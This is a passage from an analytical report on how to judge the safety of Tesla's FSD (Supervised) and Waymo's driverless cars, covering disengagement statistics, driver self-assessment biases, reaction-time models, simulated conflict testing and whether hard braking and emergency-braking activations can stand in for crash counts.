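These accounts can all be true. At one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, the chance of driving 20,000 miles without one is about 1 in 28,000. If 100,000 owners each drove that far, three or four would do so by luck, and reporters would hear about those drives. Such a streak would be much more likely on long highway trips and nearly impossible on Queensland's roundabouts, school zones and merges, so owners' results will depend on which of these their roads resemble.

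Drivers may also intervene less because they trust the system more. Tesla attributes its falling disengagement rate both to more reliable software and to drivers growing more comfortable with it. Tesla credits the software because collision rates fell over the same period, and on urban collector roads they clearly did. On highways the rate of major collisions rose 17%, which is well within chance, so the highway data give no evidence of either improvement or growing carelessness.

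Teslas running FSD version 14.3.3 or later display the miles driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. A driver with a long streak has a small reason to wait a moment longer before taking over. If many drivers wait, intervention counts will fall without a change in the software.

### Why impressions mislead

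Owners often compare the system with themselves, and studies before Nees's survey had already found that drivers overrate their own driving. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked 161 people in the United States and Sweden to rank their driving against the rest of their group. Among the Americans, 88% ranked themselves safer than the median, as did 77% of the Swedes. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans. More than 90% of those who answered on a percentile scale placed themselves above the median for safety in their state, and half placed themselves in the safest 30%.

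Experience does little to correct drivers who overrate their own driving, because major collisions are so rare that a crash-free record is weak evidence about a driver, just as a crash-free year is about a system. Over ten years, 94% of drivers with the ordinary rate of major collisions would have none, as would 89% of drivers with twice that rate. Overrating their own driving could bias owners' opinions of the software in either direction. They may think it drives worse than they do when it doesn't, or be too confident that they would catch its mistakes.

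Memory distorts the count too. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. An owner remembers the night the car braked for a deer and the afternoon it drifted towards a kerb, but forgets thousands of uneventful miles. Both events are evidence of what the software can do, but the owner's sense of how often they happen is much less reliable. Writing down the mileage along with each event would improve it.

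Uneventful miles build a driver's trust in the system. Someone who drives 30 miles a day with it on would have had a critical disengagement about every four days on version 10.12.2, based on Roth's figure of 128 miles between them. On version 14, the gap is about 65 days. That driver can rightly conclude that the software has improved enormously, but two uneventful months can't show that it crashes less often than a person. A writer for Electrek who has urged caution for over a decade now often travels hundreds of miles without intervening, and admits to "becoming more complacent". At version 14's rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, a 300-mile trip will pass without one 86% of the time.

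AMCI's director, Guy Mangiamele, similarly warns in Cannon's article that smoother driving will "lull a driver into a false sense of security". These are the opinions of experienced users, and a controlled study of drivers' trust would be better evidence. The effect is plausible, though, because passengers can feel how smoothly a car drives. Zheng writes that the car often drove with a precision humans would struggle to match, but also made mistakes an experienced driver wouldn't make. In 55% of the 30 km/h zones that Johanna.be tested, FSD averaged 44 km/h, a speed that feels calm to a passenger on a quiet street.

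### The same test for sceptics

People who distrust the system also generalise from what they happened to see. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers, who had annotated video from cars using FSD so that engineers could train the software. Seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. They described cars hitting animals without braking, speeding, and coming close to children in the street.

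The labellers saw far more driving than any owner does, but only the clips that Tesla managers assigned to them. One group, known informally as the "trauma team", worked on near-misses with pedestrians, so it would have seen failures all day, however rare they were across the fleet. The interviewees were also a selected group: nine former employees who agreed to talk, from a department that had grown to about 300 people. Reuters did not see the videos itself.

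Human drivers would look no better if they were judged by clips of their crashes. The 12,668 major collisions in hand-driven Teslas amount to about 42 a day, and someone who watched only those for a year might well refuse to ride with a human driver. Neither collection of clips gives a crash rate without the number of miles driven. Tesla's own compilations of last-second avoidance have the same problem, except that they select successes instead of failures.

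The labellers' testimony is stronger on what the software can get wrong. Two of them described drivers taking over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. If their accounts are accurate, even a few such clips would prove that the failure happened. Five said that speeding appeared regularly, which agrees with what Johanna.be measured on Belgian roads. One also described office screens showing FSD's miles between interventions, which went "up and down like the stock market" with each update. That recollection deserves more weight than the clips because the figure on the screens took into account how far the cars had driven.

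## Do reaction time, hazard anticipation and consistency predict crashes?

Researchers have compared people's reaction time, hazard anticipation and consistency with their crash records. Drivers who recognise hazards early and have few lapses crash less. Fast reactions help in an emergency, but some groups of drivers with excellent reactions have poor crash records.

### What a reaction time contains

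Traffic engineers call reaction time "perception-response time". The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for US road-safety staff, divides it into detecting an object, identifying it, deciding what to do and responding. Timing usually starts when the object enters the driver's view and stops when the driver begins to press the brake or turn the wheel. Brakes then take a moment to build up force, and Visual Expert, the website of the human-factors specialist Marc Green, counts this separately as "device time". Published reaction times can therefore differ because only some include the braking delay.

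In 2000, Green reviewed many braking experiments. Drivers who knew when and where a brake signal would come needed 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to respond. They needed about 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but ordinary signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into their path. Expectation alone changes the response time by a factor of two. Drivers also respond faster when the situation is urgent, typically in under a second if they are already close to the stop line when a light turns yellow.

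Markkula (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, argued against treating reaction time as a fixed property of the driver. Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo built on that work, reviewing experiments in which average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The time gap to the car in front when it began to brake explained 88% of the variation.

In this account, a driver always has some expectation of what other road users will do. Evidence against that expectation is surprising, and the driver acts once enough of it has built up. Reaction time should therefore be measured from the first surprising evidence, which may come well after the object first appears. For example, brake lights are expected on a car approaching a red light but surprising on an empty freeway.

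To turn this into a formula, the researchers took rear-end crashes and near-crashes from the SHRP 2 recordings and kept 36 in which the driver was unimpaired and watching the road. For each one they marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it had become clear that the gap was closing. The time between those two points is the ramp-up time, and the best-fitting line was:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

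The fitted response time is 0.63 seconds for a hazard that is obvious at once and 1.57 seconds for one that takes two seconds to become clear. Green's fixed 1.25 seconds would be too long for the first and too short for the second. The correlation is 0.55, so the time a hazard takes to become clear explains only about 30% of the variation in response time among these 36 drivers.

Waiting can also be the right response in a head-on conflict, because the oncoming driver may return to their own lane. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), which combines simulator and real-road data, describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response. If reaction time were measured from when the oncoming car crossed the line, it would include the wait, and a driver who sensibly waited would appear slow to react.

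Passengers who say that the car "reacted instantly" usually haven't timed it from the right moment, since the car may have been tracking the hazard for several seconds. Controlled tests measure reaction time better. In one reported by InsideEVs, a YouTuber used a pulley to pull a human-shaped dummy into the road in front of Teslas travelling at 23 mph. A car with Tesla's older computer and version 12.6.4 of FSD took 1.065 seconds to react. The published percentages imply about 0.67 seconds for the same computer with a reduced version 14. At that speed, the software improvement means the car travels 4 metres less before reacting. To compare the cars with people, human drivers would have to meet the same dummy without knowing that it was coming.

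### How much a second is worth

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.78 m/s) when an obstacle appears 80 m ahead, and its brakes slow it by 7 m/s². Once the brakes are on, the car needs this distance to stop:

27.78² ÷ (2 × 7) = 55.1 m

With a response time of 0.5 seconds, it first travels 13.9 m at full speed, so it stops after 69 m, 11 m short of the obstacle. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it first travels 41.7 m, which leaves 38.3 m for braking:

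impact speed = √(27.78² − 2 × 7 × 38.3) = 15.3 m/s, or 55 km/h

The table adds the same calculation for a car that was travelling 10 km/h slower.

| Response time | Starting at 100 km/h | Starting at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | Stops 11 m short | Stops 23 m short |
| 1.0 second | Hits at 23 km/h | Stops 10 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits at 55 km/h | Hits at 20 km/h |
| No response | Hits at 100 km/h | Hits at 90 km/h |

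A one-second difference in response time can determine whether a driver crashes. But the driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would benefit slightly more from driving 10 km/h slower than from responding half a second sooner. At about 88 km/h, that driver would stop in time.

Reacting one second sooner prevents a crash only for some hazards. At 100 km/h, the driver who reacts sooner needs 69 m to stop and the other needs 97 m. If an obstacle appears less than 69 m ahead, both hit it, though the one who reacts sooner hits it less hard. If it appears more than 97 m ahead, both stop in time.

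Beyond 97 m, a crash happens only if the driver fails to respond in time, and the worst case is an object that the driver or software never recognises. For example, software might always respond in 0.5 seconds but miss one obstacle in 1,000, while a person takes 1.5 seconds but never misses one. If the obstacles appear 120 m ahead, the person never crashes and the software hits one in 1,000 at full speed. The software's average response time is still 0.5 seconds, because a missed obstacle has no response time to include in the average. By the rule of three, showing that the miss rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test runs without a miss, and nobody repeats a track test with a dummy that many times.

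NHTSA investigators reviewed 956 crashes from before August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been on, and observed a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. A faster average response would not have prevented crashes in which neither the software nor the supervising driver responded at all.

### Seeing the hazard early

Hazard anticipation means recognising trouble before it becomes an emergency. Psychologists measure it with video clips filmed from a driver's position. Viewers press a button when they spot a developing hazard, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, and their score depends on how early they press it.

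Hazard anticipation is a different skill from fast braking. One study of drivers aged 65 and over set the pass mark at an average response time of 6.68 seconds, much longer than it takes to move a foot to the brake. Tests like this mostly measure how long drivers take to notice that an ordinary scene is becoming dangerous, and experienced drivers do better on them than novices.

Britain requires learner drivers to pass a hazard perception test because of this research. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, by the British transport research laboratory TRL, lists the reasons: examiners can measure the skill objectively, it improves with experience and training, and people who have more of it tend to crash less.

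The Australian state of Queensland introduced a similar test in 2008. Horswill, Hill and Wetton report in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* that drivers who failed it were 25% more likely to crash in the following year, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 48%. They adjusted for age, sex and how much people drove, and counted only crashes in which the driver's car was moving, excluding parking and reversing.

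The link is real, but it is a weak basis for predicting what any one driver will do. If 60 of every 1,000 drivers who passed had such a crash within a year, about 75 of every 1,000 who failed would have one. The researchers chose the pass mark using a statistical curve that shows how well each possible cut-off separates drivers who crash from those who don't. If they used the same drivers to choose the mark and to measure the link, the 25% difference is probably somewhat too high. The study of older drivers found a stronger link, but it relied on self-reported crashes. Among its 271 participants, those slower than the pass mark were 2.3 times as likely to have reported a crash.

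Tesla claims that FSD (Supervised) anticipates, listing "anticipatory behavior" on its dashboard among the properties that emerge when a neural network learns to imitate good human driving. The claim is plausible, since human drivers in the training clips slow down early, and owners regularly report anticipation. The software can't press a button when it detects a hazard, as people do in a test, but testers could run it on hazard clips and record when its planned speed begins to fall. The results would still need to be compared with the software's crashes, because the Queensland link holds for people who had recently taken a driving test. That link may also partly reflect caution or conscientiousness, which accompany the skill in people but need not in software.

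### Lapses

Consistency matters because a driver's risk varies so much from one drive to the next. In the analysis of SHRP 2 recordings that Goodall drew on, Thomas Dingus and colleagues at Virginia Tech measured this variation using 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage. They calculated an odds ratio for each driver state relative to model driving. Because crashes are rare, an odds ratio of 2 means roughly twice the risk.

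| Driver state or behaviour | Odds ratio for a crash |
|---|---|
| Distraction of any kind | 2.0 |
| Drowsiness or fatigue | 3.4 |
| Visible anger, sadness or agitation | 9.8 |
| Speeding and driving too fast for conditions | 12.8 |
| Alcohol or drugs | 35.9 |

The figure for alcohol and drugs is imprecise because the cameras recorded few impaired drivers in ordinary driving. Speeding is a choice and doesn't require a lapse of attention. The university's summary, *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (Virginia Tech, 2016), reports that speeding raises crash risk to about 13 times the baseline. Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* re-analyses the estimates for speeding and other illegal or reckless manoeuvres.

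These ratios explain why a driver can look excellent on almost every trip and still be dangerous. Take someone who drives drunk on one trip in 100 and is sober and attentive on the rest:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 36 = 1.35

Someone who drives drunk 1% of the time, at 36 times the sober crash risk, has an overall risk 35% higher than a driver who is always sober. That 1% of driving accounts for 27% of the person's total risk (0.36 ÷ 1.35), but a passenger on a randomly chosen trip has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

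Dingus and colleagues found driver-related factors (error, impairment, fatigue or distraction) in almost 90% of crashes. A factor can be present without causing the crash, so figures like this don't show that software could remove 90% of crashes, though people often quote them that way. Distraction appeared in about two-thirds of these crashes, yet Goodall's attentive driver crashed only a third less than drivers in general. The software would also add errors of its own.

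Tesla says FSD (Supervised) mitigates human error "through consistent attention and predictable behavior". The claim about attention is hard to dispute, since a computer doesn't drink, text or get sleepy. But InsideEVs, reporting on AMCI's 2024 test, wrote that FSD could handle the same situation flawlessly dozens of times and then fail without warning. By the rule of three, a system that passes 50 times without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. In Tesla's own tests on fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so about 77 fell short, though Tesla counted no safety-critical events among them.

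Software failures are also correlated. If a software version misreads a stop sign, every car running that version may misread it, whereas a tired driver missing the sign doesn't make other drivers more likely to miss it. Engineers can fix a software fault across the whole fleet at once, which isn't possible with tiredness, but until they do, the fault can affect every car that passes the sign.

A smooth ride is weak evidence of how often either kind of lapse occurs, because staying centered in the lane and braking gently show how the car performs in routine driving, where few crashes begin.

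### Skilled drivers with bad records

In the 1970s Allan Williams and Brian O'Neill of the IIHS compared the road records of licensed race drivers with those of ordinary drivers. Race drivers should have better car control than almost anyone, but their records on public roads were worse, which shows that exceptional skill at the wheel is not enough to produce a good crash record. The finding doesn't prove that racing makes people dangerous, because people who enjoy speed may be more likely to take up racing and may drive more miles.

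Young drivers have quicker reflexes than older drivers but much worse safety records, as Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon emeritus professor who studies automated vehicle safety, points out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). According to IIHS, US teenage drivers have roughly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. Inexperience explains part of the difference, as do the speeds teenagers choose, the hours they drive and the passengers they carry.

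A simple piece of arithmetic explains how skill and safety can come apart. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues separate the ability to stay out of conflicts from the ability to escape a conflict once in it. A driver's crash rate is the product of the two:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

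Suppose an ordinary driver crashes in one conflict out of 100, and a driver with very fast reflexes in one out of 200. If the second driver speeds and follows closely, and so gets into three times as many conflicts, that driver crashes 1.5 times as often as the first. Reaction time affects only how likely a conflict is to end in a crash, while anticipation and speed mostly affect how many conflicts a driver gets into.

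For driver assistance, the software's choice of speed and following distance deserves at least as much attention as its reactions. Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD (Supervised) exceed the detected speed limit where surrounding traffic does. Tesla says that in 708 randomly selected European samples in which the system was over the limit, it drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed cases. Matching the traffic reduces conflicts with drivers behind who want to overtake, but a faster car still needs more distance to stop for a pedestrian, whatever the speed of the cars around it.

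### Replaying the same conflict

A fair comparison of reactions requires the human and the machine to face the same traffic conflict. On the road they face different ones, partly because a driver who anticipates hazards well gets into fewer. Simulation solves this by replaying the same conflict for both.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public description of how a company tests its driverless software before it removes the safety drivers in a new area. Waymo's engineers collect conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They draw these from crash databases, the SHRP 2 recordings and Waymo's own test driving, then stage them on a closed track or build them entirely in simulation. The software drives through each conflict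 in a simulator that includes its processing delays.

The test then puts a model of a human driver in the same conflict. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", and takes its response time from the formula by Engström and colleagues. After that delay, the test simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. A real driver must pick one maneuver and doesn't always watch the road, so NIEON sets a higher standard than the average driver.

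Waymo's software must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events. It must meet this standard in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, in all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined, and in all conflicts with vehicles combined. For San Francisco and central Phoenix, engineers tested the software on more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists, and it passed.

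Passing this test doesn't give a crash rate, because the engineers don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. The test also leaves out sensor failures and conflicts that the car itself causes, which Waymo examines by other methods. When the team reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by its test drivers, 106 (25%) were of a kind that the scenario library didn't yet contain, and the team added them.

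Counting contacts can also make more cautious driving look worse. One Waymo software release braked lightly for a crossing pedestrian and passed close by, while the next release braked earlier and harder. The newer release had more collisions in that group of simulations, but Waymo judged its behaviour more conservative and kept it.

Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to 16 conflicts from real fatal crashes. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with Waymo's software, and separately with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver. Overall, the software reduced serious-injury risk by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%, and the software did better in every conflict. This is strong evidence about emergency responses, but 16 conflicts is a small set, and Waymo built the software, the model and the simulator.

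### What a replay leaves out

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a queued car and crossed quickly between it and a stopped SUV, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. She reported minor injuries. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicts a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

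If both braked at 7 m/s², those speeds mean the software began braking about 0.3 seconds before the modelled human would have. That is a large gain at such short range, and Waymo can fairly claim it.

Koopman's objection, as Axios reports it, is that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down earlier amid the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route. The speeds allow a rough check. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the drop in the square of its speed. Going from 17 to 6 mph takes:

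17² − 6² = 253

Braking distance is proportional to speed squared, so a full stop from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225 units. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked just as hard from 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Comparing the car with a model human who also starts at 17 mph doesn't test whether 17 mph was the right speed. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release the video, which might show what the girl was doing before she emerged. NHTSA said it would examine whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone.

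Scenario tests generally have the same gap. They focus on avoiding collisions and neglect how well a vehicle drives overall, according to *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024).

Waymo's newer model, the Reference Driver or ReD, is meant to narrow this gap. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The simulated driver estimates another car's distance and speed as a person does, from how large the car looks and how fast it seems to grow. It predicts many possible paths for that car, giving more weight to lawful ones until the car starts breaking the rules. Surprise builds up as the current plan looks worse, and once it passes a threshold, the model searches for a new plan, which may combine braking and swerving.

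The researchers tuned the model by hand on two situations, a car ahead braking suddenly and an oncoming car crossing the line. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, a car failing to yield at an intersection. In all three, it closely reproduced how people behaved in earlier studies. Waymo (2026) also says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. All three published tests begin with another driver doing something dangerous, so they support the claim that the model reproduces people's responses much more than the claim that it can represent anticipation. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outsiders can test both claims.

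### The "competent and careful" driver

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do the driving themselves in certain conditions, at first only up to 60 km/h. In situations the regulation doesn't spell out, the system must minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could, according to Lexploria's copy of the text.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as handling a critical situation well. It warns that an overly careful driver model would make an automated car too cautious to be practical. The regulation requires some care directly by setting minimum following distances, such as 26.7 m, or 1.6 seconds, at 60 km/h.

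The regulation's first driver models either did nothing or braked fully once they had identified a danger, so they left out the defensive driver who eases off early. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman) tested the two models in the regulation's Annex 3 on 38 real near-crashes. Both models behaved differently from the drivers involved, and one braked later than they did. A system could therefore match that model and still be worse than ordinary drivers who avoided a crash.

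Newer UN rules for automated driving give manufacturers more choice of method. A proposed amendment to the guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account, and no approach would count as better than another. This avoids making a flawed model the standard, but two companies could both claim to match a competent and careful driver while measuring different things.

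Regulation 157 doesn't apply to FSD (Supervised), because a person remains responsible for watching the road. Engineers could still simulate the same traffic conflicts with Tesla's software and with a model of a human driver, which would be far better evidence about the software's reactions than clips of narrow escapes. The results would describe only the software unless the simulation also included the supervising driver and the time they need to take over.

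## Can near-misses and hard braking stand in for crashes?

Near-misses and hard braking happen far more often than crashes, so studies that use them as surrogate measures can get results much sooner. In Tesla's North American figures for 2025, cars using FSD (Supervised) had about 177 automatic emergency braking (AEB) activations for every major collision. These measures are useful only if they rise and fall with crashes. Tesla publishes AEB activations and collisions for the same cars, which allows a rough test of this.

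### What researchers count

Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind one travelling at 15 m/s, closes the gap at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. If the car ahead were stationary, the time to collision would be 1.5 seconds. The measure misses some dangerous driving, because two cars 5 m apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision. When paths cross, researchers use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

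In a near-crash, someone has to brake, steer or accelerate suddenly to avoid a crash. Researchers usually identify near-crashes from video. Detecting hard braking takes only a speed sensor and a threshold, so cars and phones can record it automatically. How often automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates depends on how the manufacturer has set the system.

The number of "hard brakes" depends on the threshold chosen, as *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* points out, and thresholds vary widely. Tesla's European evidence uses 3 m/s², while a traffic-signal study described in *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) used 2.64 m/s². *Investigating the Significant Individual Historical Factors of Driving Risk* cites a study that treated a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² as a near-crash, though many drivers brake that hard at an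 ordinary red light. The paper's own threshold is 0.4 m/s², roughly the deceleration from lifting off the accelerator, but this may be a mistake for 0.4 g, which is about ten times as much.

The number of near-crashes per crash isn't constant either. *Crashing Left vs. Right* counts 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes in the SHRP 2 recordings (a larger set than the 1,148 crashes Goodall used), or 1.6 near-crashes per crash. In the earlier 100-car study, which recorded 2 million miles of driving around Washington, DC, *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* found 760 usable near-crash records and 68 crash records, or 11 per crash. Much of the difference probably comes from definitions, since SHRP 2 counted any contact, and even a single tyre leaving the road, as a crash. Applying the 100-car ratio to SHRP 2's near-crashes would predict about 200 crashes instead of 1,465.

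### What a valid surrogate needs

According to *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research, Guo and colleagues proposed that near-crashes used to study distracted driving should have similar causes to crashes, and that the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated. Researchers still dispute whether a surrogate for crashes can be valid in general or only for a particular purpose.

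Comparing software with a person requires more than a correlation. The previous section split the crash rate into conflicts per mile and the share of conflicts that end in a crash, and the same split works for any surrogate:

crashes per mile = surrogate events per mile × crashes per surrogate event

A surrogate measures only the first term, the rate of events. If a system halves the number of events, the crash rate also halves if the same share of them end in crashes, but it doesn't change if that share doubles. A surrogate is therefore valid for judging software only if crashes fall in proportion to events when the software is driving.

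Even if drivers who brake hard more often also crash more, reducing hard braking won't necessarily reduce crashes. Someone who brakes hard every day probably follows too closely or looks at the road too little, and those habits cause the crashes. Teaching that person to press the pedal more softly would lower the hard-braking count without changing the habits.

### Evidence from drivers and roads

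*Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) concludes that the literature generally supports using high-force events, especially hard braking, to predict crash risk. Tesla cites a 2012 study by Simons-Morton and colleagues that linked hard cornering to crashes and near-crashes, and a 2019 study by Ambros and colleagues that found more crashes on curves where more drivers exceeded about 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The 2019 study compares curves, so it shows which curves are dangerous. A driver who takes every curve gently could still be dangerous in other ways.

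Road engineers use hard braking to find dangerous places. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a comparison at eight intersections with traffic lights, where hard braking correlated strongly with rear-end crashes over 4.5 years. This held for braking more than 400 feet before the stop line, presumably because drivers there are reaching the back of a queue.

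Li and colleagues ran a much larger test on roughly 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. They matched hard-braking events from cars using Google's Android Auto in September 2025 with ten years of police-reported crashes, about 1.7 million in all. In a month, about 18 times as many segments had a recorded hard-braking event as had a reported crash. After they adjusted for traffic volume, road type, ramps and lanes, segments with more hard braking had significantly more crashes in both states.

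The size of the link varied, however. The model uses the logarithm of the hard-braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming a natural logarithm, doubling the hard-braking rate goes with this many more crashes:

Virginia: 2^0.23 = 1.17, or 17% more

California: 2^0.02 = 1.014, or 1.4% more

The researchers' example of a dangerous place is a 100-metre stretch of freeway near San Francisco, where traffic entering from another freeway crosses traffic leaving for it. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways. Under the California coefficient, a braking rate 70 times higher predicts only about 9% more crashes, because the model attributes most of the danger to features such as the ramps. Hard braking correctly identified a dangerous place, but a transport department couldn't use it to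 estimate how many crashes a redesign would prevent.

The braking data came from a single recent month and the crash data from earlier years. Li and colleagues note that this limits the finding to stable features such as road layout. The study also compares roads, not drivers, so it is much stronger evidence that hard braking reveals a bad merge than that a driver who brakes less hard crashes less.

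### Tesla's Safety Score

Insurers use telematics, meaning driving data that cars or phones transmit, to judge individual people. Tesla scores its owners from 0 to 100 and uses the score in pricing its own insurance. Tesla's *Safety Score* gives the formula for version 3.0, which Tesla derived from over 26.5 billion miles of driving:

predicted collisions per million miles = 0.3278 × 1.2590^(hard braking) × 1.0078^(aggressive turning) × 1.0019^(unsafe following) × 1.1810^(forced disengagement) × 1.0301^(late-night driving) × 1.0398^(speeding) × 1.0110^(unbuckled driving)

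score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions per million miles

Each exponent is a percentage, except forced disengagement, which is 1 if the car switched off driver assistance because the driver ignored warnings, and 0 otherwise. The definitions below come from Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, which describes version 2.2.

| Habit | What the car measures | Effect on predicted collisions |
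|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Share of braking above 0.1 g that exceeds 0.3 g | +26% per percentage point |
| Forced disengagement | Whether it happened | +18% |
| Speeding | Share of time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than the car ahead | +4.0% per point |
| Late-night driving | Share of time between 11 pm and 4 am, weighted by hour | +3.0% per point |
| Unbuckled driving | Share of time above 10 mph without a seatbelt | +1.1% per point |
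| Aggressive turning | Share of turning above 0.2 g that exceeds 0.4 g | +0.8% per point |
| Unsafe following | Share of following within 3 seconds that is within 1 second, at 50 mph or more | +0.2% per point |

For a driver with 3% hard braking, 5% aggressive turning, 20% unsafe following, 2% late-night driving and 1% speeding, the formula predicts 0.78 collisions per million miles, which gives a score of 74. Without the hard braking, the prediction would halve to 0.39 and the score would rise to 96. Tailgating is dangerous but affects the prediction much less, perhaps because people who tailgate also brake hard and the braking term already captures most of their risk. The weights describe which habits predict collisions, so changing one habit alone won't necessarily change the risk by the amount in the table.

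A driver can also improve the hard-braking figure without having fewer emergencies. Suppose a driver spends 100 seconds braking above 0.1 g, three of them above 0.3 g. Adding 50 seconds of unnecessary moderate braking cuts the hard-braking share from 3% to 2% and the predicted collision rate by 21%. Tesla has fixed one similar problem in newer cars, which ignore hard braking when they detect a yellow light, so drivers have less reason to run the light to protect their score.

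Tesla doesn't apply the formula to miles driven on FSD (Supervised) or to the five seconds after the system switches off. It gives the FSD miles a score of 100, so someone who scores 74 when driving by hand and uses the system for half of their miles gets 87 overall.

A score of 100 corresponds to 0.33 collisions per million miles. The formula seems to count roughly what Tesla's European evidence calls major collisions. Hand-driven Teslas had 0.51 of those per million miles in 2025, which would give a score of 90, whereas including minor collisions would give the average driver a score of 1. If the formula does count major collisions, Tesla can defend a score of 100 for FSD (Supervised), which had 0.20 per million miles, though with more highway driving. That defence relies on collision counts, not on how gently the software brakes or turns.

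The exclusion is reasonable because the score is meant to give drivers feedback, and the software's braking isn't the driver's doing. The weights also come from human driving, and nothing in the formula shows that they would be valid for software.

### Tesla's AEB figures against its collision figures

Tesla uses surrogates to argue for the software's safety in the evidence it compiled for European regulators. EU member states may vote on approval as early as 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC)'s *Q&A* (2026). Tesla reasons that AEB acts only when a crash is imminent, so fewer activations mean fewer near-crashes. It cites an IIHS finding that cars with AEB have about 50% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes. That finding shows that having AEB prevents crashes, but not that a car whose AEB activates half as often will crash half as often.

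The RDW reports that its data experts checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate and reviewed the statistical analysis, so the counts are probably sound. The table compares FSD (Supervised) with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, in North America in 2025. The first three columns of figures are rate ratios, so 0.27 means 73% fewer events per mile.

| Road class | AEB activations | Major collisions | Minor collisions | AEB activations per major collision, by hand | AEB activations per major collision, with FSD |
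|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 557 | 263 |
| Arterial | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 383 | 239 |
| Urban collector | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 304 | 115 |
| Local | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 344 | 94 |

AEB activations and collisions both fell on every road class, but AEB activations fell by a larger percentage, so they overstate the safety gain. They are also a poor guide to where the software helps most. Local roads had the largest fall in AEB activations, at 84%, and the smallest fall in major collisions. If major collisions on local roads had also fallen by 84%, there would have been about 13 instead of 49.

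The last two columns show that the second term of the equation changes when the software is driving. On local roads, hand-driven Teslas had one major collision for every 344 AEB activations, and cars using FSD (Supervised) had one for every 94. The rate of collisions per activation was therefore 3.7 times as high with the software driving. On arterials, where the two measures agree best, it was 1.6 times as high.

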